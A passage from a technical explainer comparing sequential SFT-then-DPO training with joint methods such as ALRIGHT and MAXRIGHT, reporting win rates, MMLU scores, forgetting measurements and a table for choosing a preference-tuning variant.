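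Neither algorithm completely removes the supervised stage, because both need a reference model. For the usual order on Pythia 1B, training that model took six epochs of SFT. MAXRIGHT needs two more runs to find the best values, but these can be reused for every λ.

Unlike ORPO, both algorithms accept demonstrations and preference pairs from separate datasets.

#### Results in the usual order

The experiments also cover SFT followed by DPO, which the theorem does not. Fernando and colleagues tested both orders on Pythia 1B with LoRA. The demonstrations were instructions answered by GPT-4, and the preference pairs came from a version of the helpful and harmless dialogues. In both orders, the later stage had more influence on the final model. When DPO came first, the final models leaned towards the SFT objective even after five epochs of DPO and one of SFT. When SFT came first, the sequential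 models had a better DPO loss than ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, but those two methods did as well or better on the SFT loss and on a combined measure of both.

Adding the two losses at every step worked about as well on Pythia as alternating, but took up to 53% longer than the sequential pipeline. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little or no extra time. These timings somewhat favour the joint methods, which could stop as soon as they reached a target, while the sequential runs had no such rule. On a small model, the summed loss doesn't have to use extra memory, because one can compute the gradient of each loss in turn and add the two before updating the weights.

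The Pythia results cover only losses and computing resources, so they don't show whether people or a judge model would prefer the text. For Llama 3 8B, trained in the usual order, Fernando and colleagues also report MMLU scores and win rates. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the dialogue test set. The columns give the epochs of SFT and DPO in the sequential run, and the joint methods used the matching λ of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

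| Method | Win rate, 3 + 1 | Win rate, 2 + 2 | Win rate, 1 + 3 | MMLU, 3 + 1 | MMLU, 2 + 2 | MMLU, 1 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Sum of both losses | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

Joint training won by about 20 to 30 points, a gap far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. The best of the three joint methods varies from column to column, so keeping both losses active seems to matter more than the schedule. No method wins consistently on MMLU, although Fernando and colleagues claim that one does. ALRIGHT or MAXRIGHT scores slightly below the sequential run in two of the three columns.

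The win rates probably reflect the data as much as forgetting. The demonstrations were detailed answers by GPT-4, while the chosen replies in the preference pairs are often short and weak. Running DPO last pulled the model towards the weaker style. When the prompt asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model produced "Lures for fish. And stuff." and trailed off, while the ALRIGHT model produced an orderly list.

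Longer answers may also have helped ALRIGHT. In one published example, about keeping coffee grounds fresh, its answer is several times as long as the reference and ends by recommending ground coffee over whole beans, yet GPT-4-Turbo chose it. Alternating could gain much less if the demonstrations and preference pairs were of similar quality.

Evidence from released models also suggests that forgetting is usually modest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, put the forgetting in Fernando and colleagues' experiments at about 2% on MMLU, which they rate as low. In their own tests of widely used models, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and factual knowledge, and larger models forgot less. However, they measured what models retain from pretraining, and a model can keep all of that while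 losing the style and format that SFT taught it.

Their way of counting is useful in a small study because an average score can stay at 70% while 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 12% go from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues count the changes from right to wrong and subtract the share expected from lucky guesses, which is (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) for k answer options and accuracies a before and b after training. With four options, that share is 3% in this example, which leaves 9% as real forgetting. By the same reasoning, a Pythia model that scores 30% on a four-option test answers only about 7% of the questions correctly without guessing, so it can't forget more than that.

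### Choosing a variant

The memory figures are for full fine-tuning and, as before, leave out activations.

| Data | Purpose | Variant | Bytes per parameter | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and pairs for the same task | A result comparable with published work | SFT, then DPO | 18 | DPO may undo part of SFT |
| Pairs with good chosen responses | One short run without a reference model | ORPO | 16 | The model imitates weak chosen responses |
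| Single responses marked good or bad | Using feedback that doesn't come in pairs | SFT, then KTO | 18 | Skipping SFT may fail on a weak base model |
| Pairs of very unequal length | A reward that doesn't grow or shrink with length | SFT, then SimPO | 16 | Nothing in the loss holds the policy near the SFT model |
| Pairs on which plain DPO lowers the chosen responses or produces endless text | Stabilising an existing pipeline | SFT, then DPO with an SFT term | 18 | A large α drowns out the preferences |
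| Demonstrations better than the pairs, or on other topics | Keeping what the demonstrations teach | ALRIGHT, or the sum of both losses | 18 | More settings to tune, and little evidence on small models |
| Pairs for a task the base model already attempts | Testing whether SFT is necessary | DPO and KTO from the base model, next to SFT and DPO | 18 | Responses that never end |
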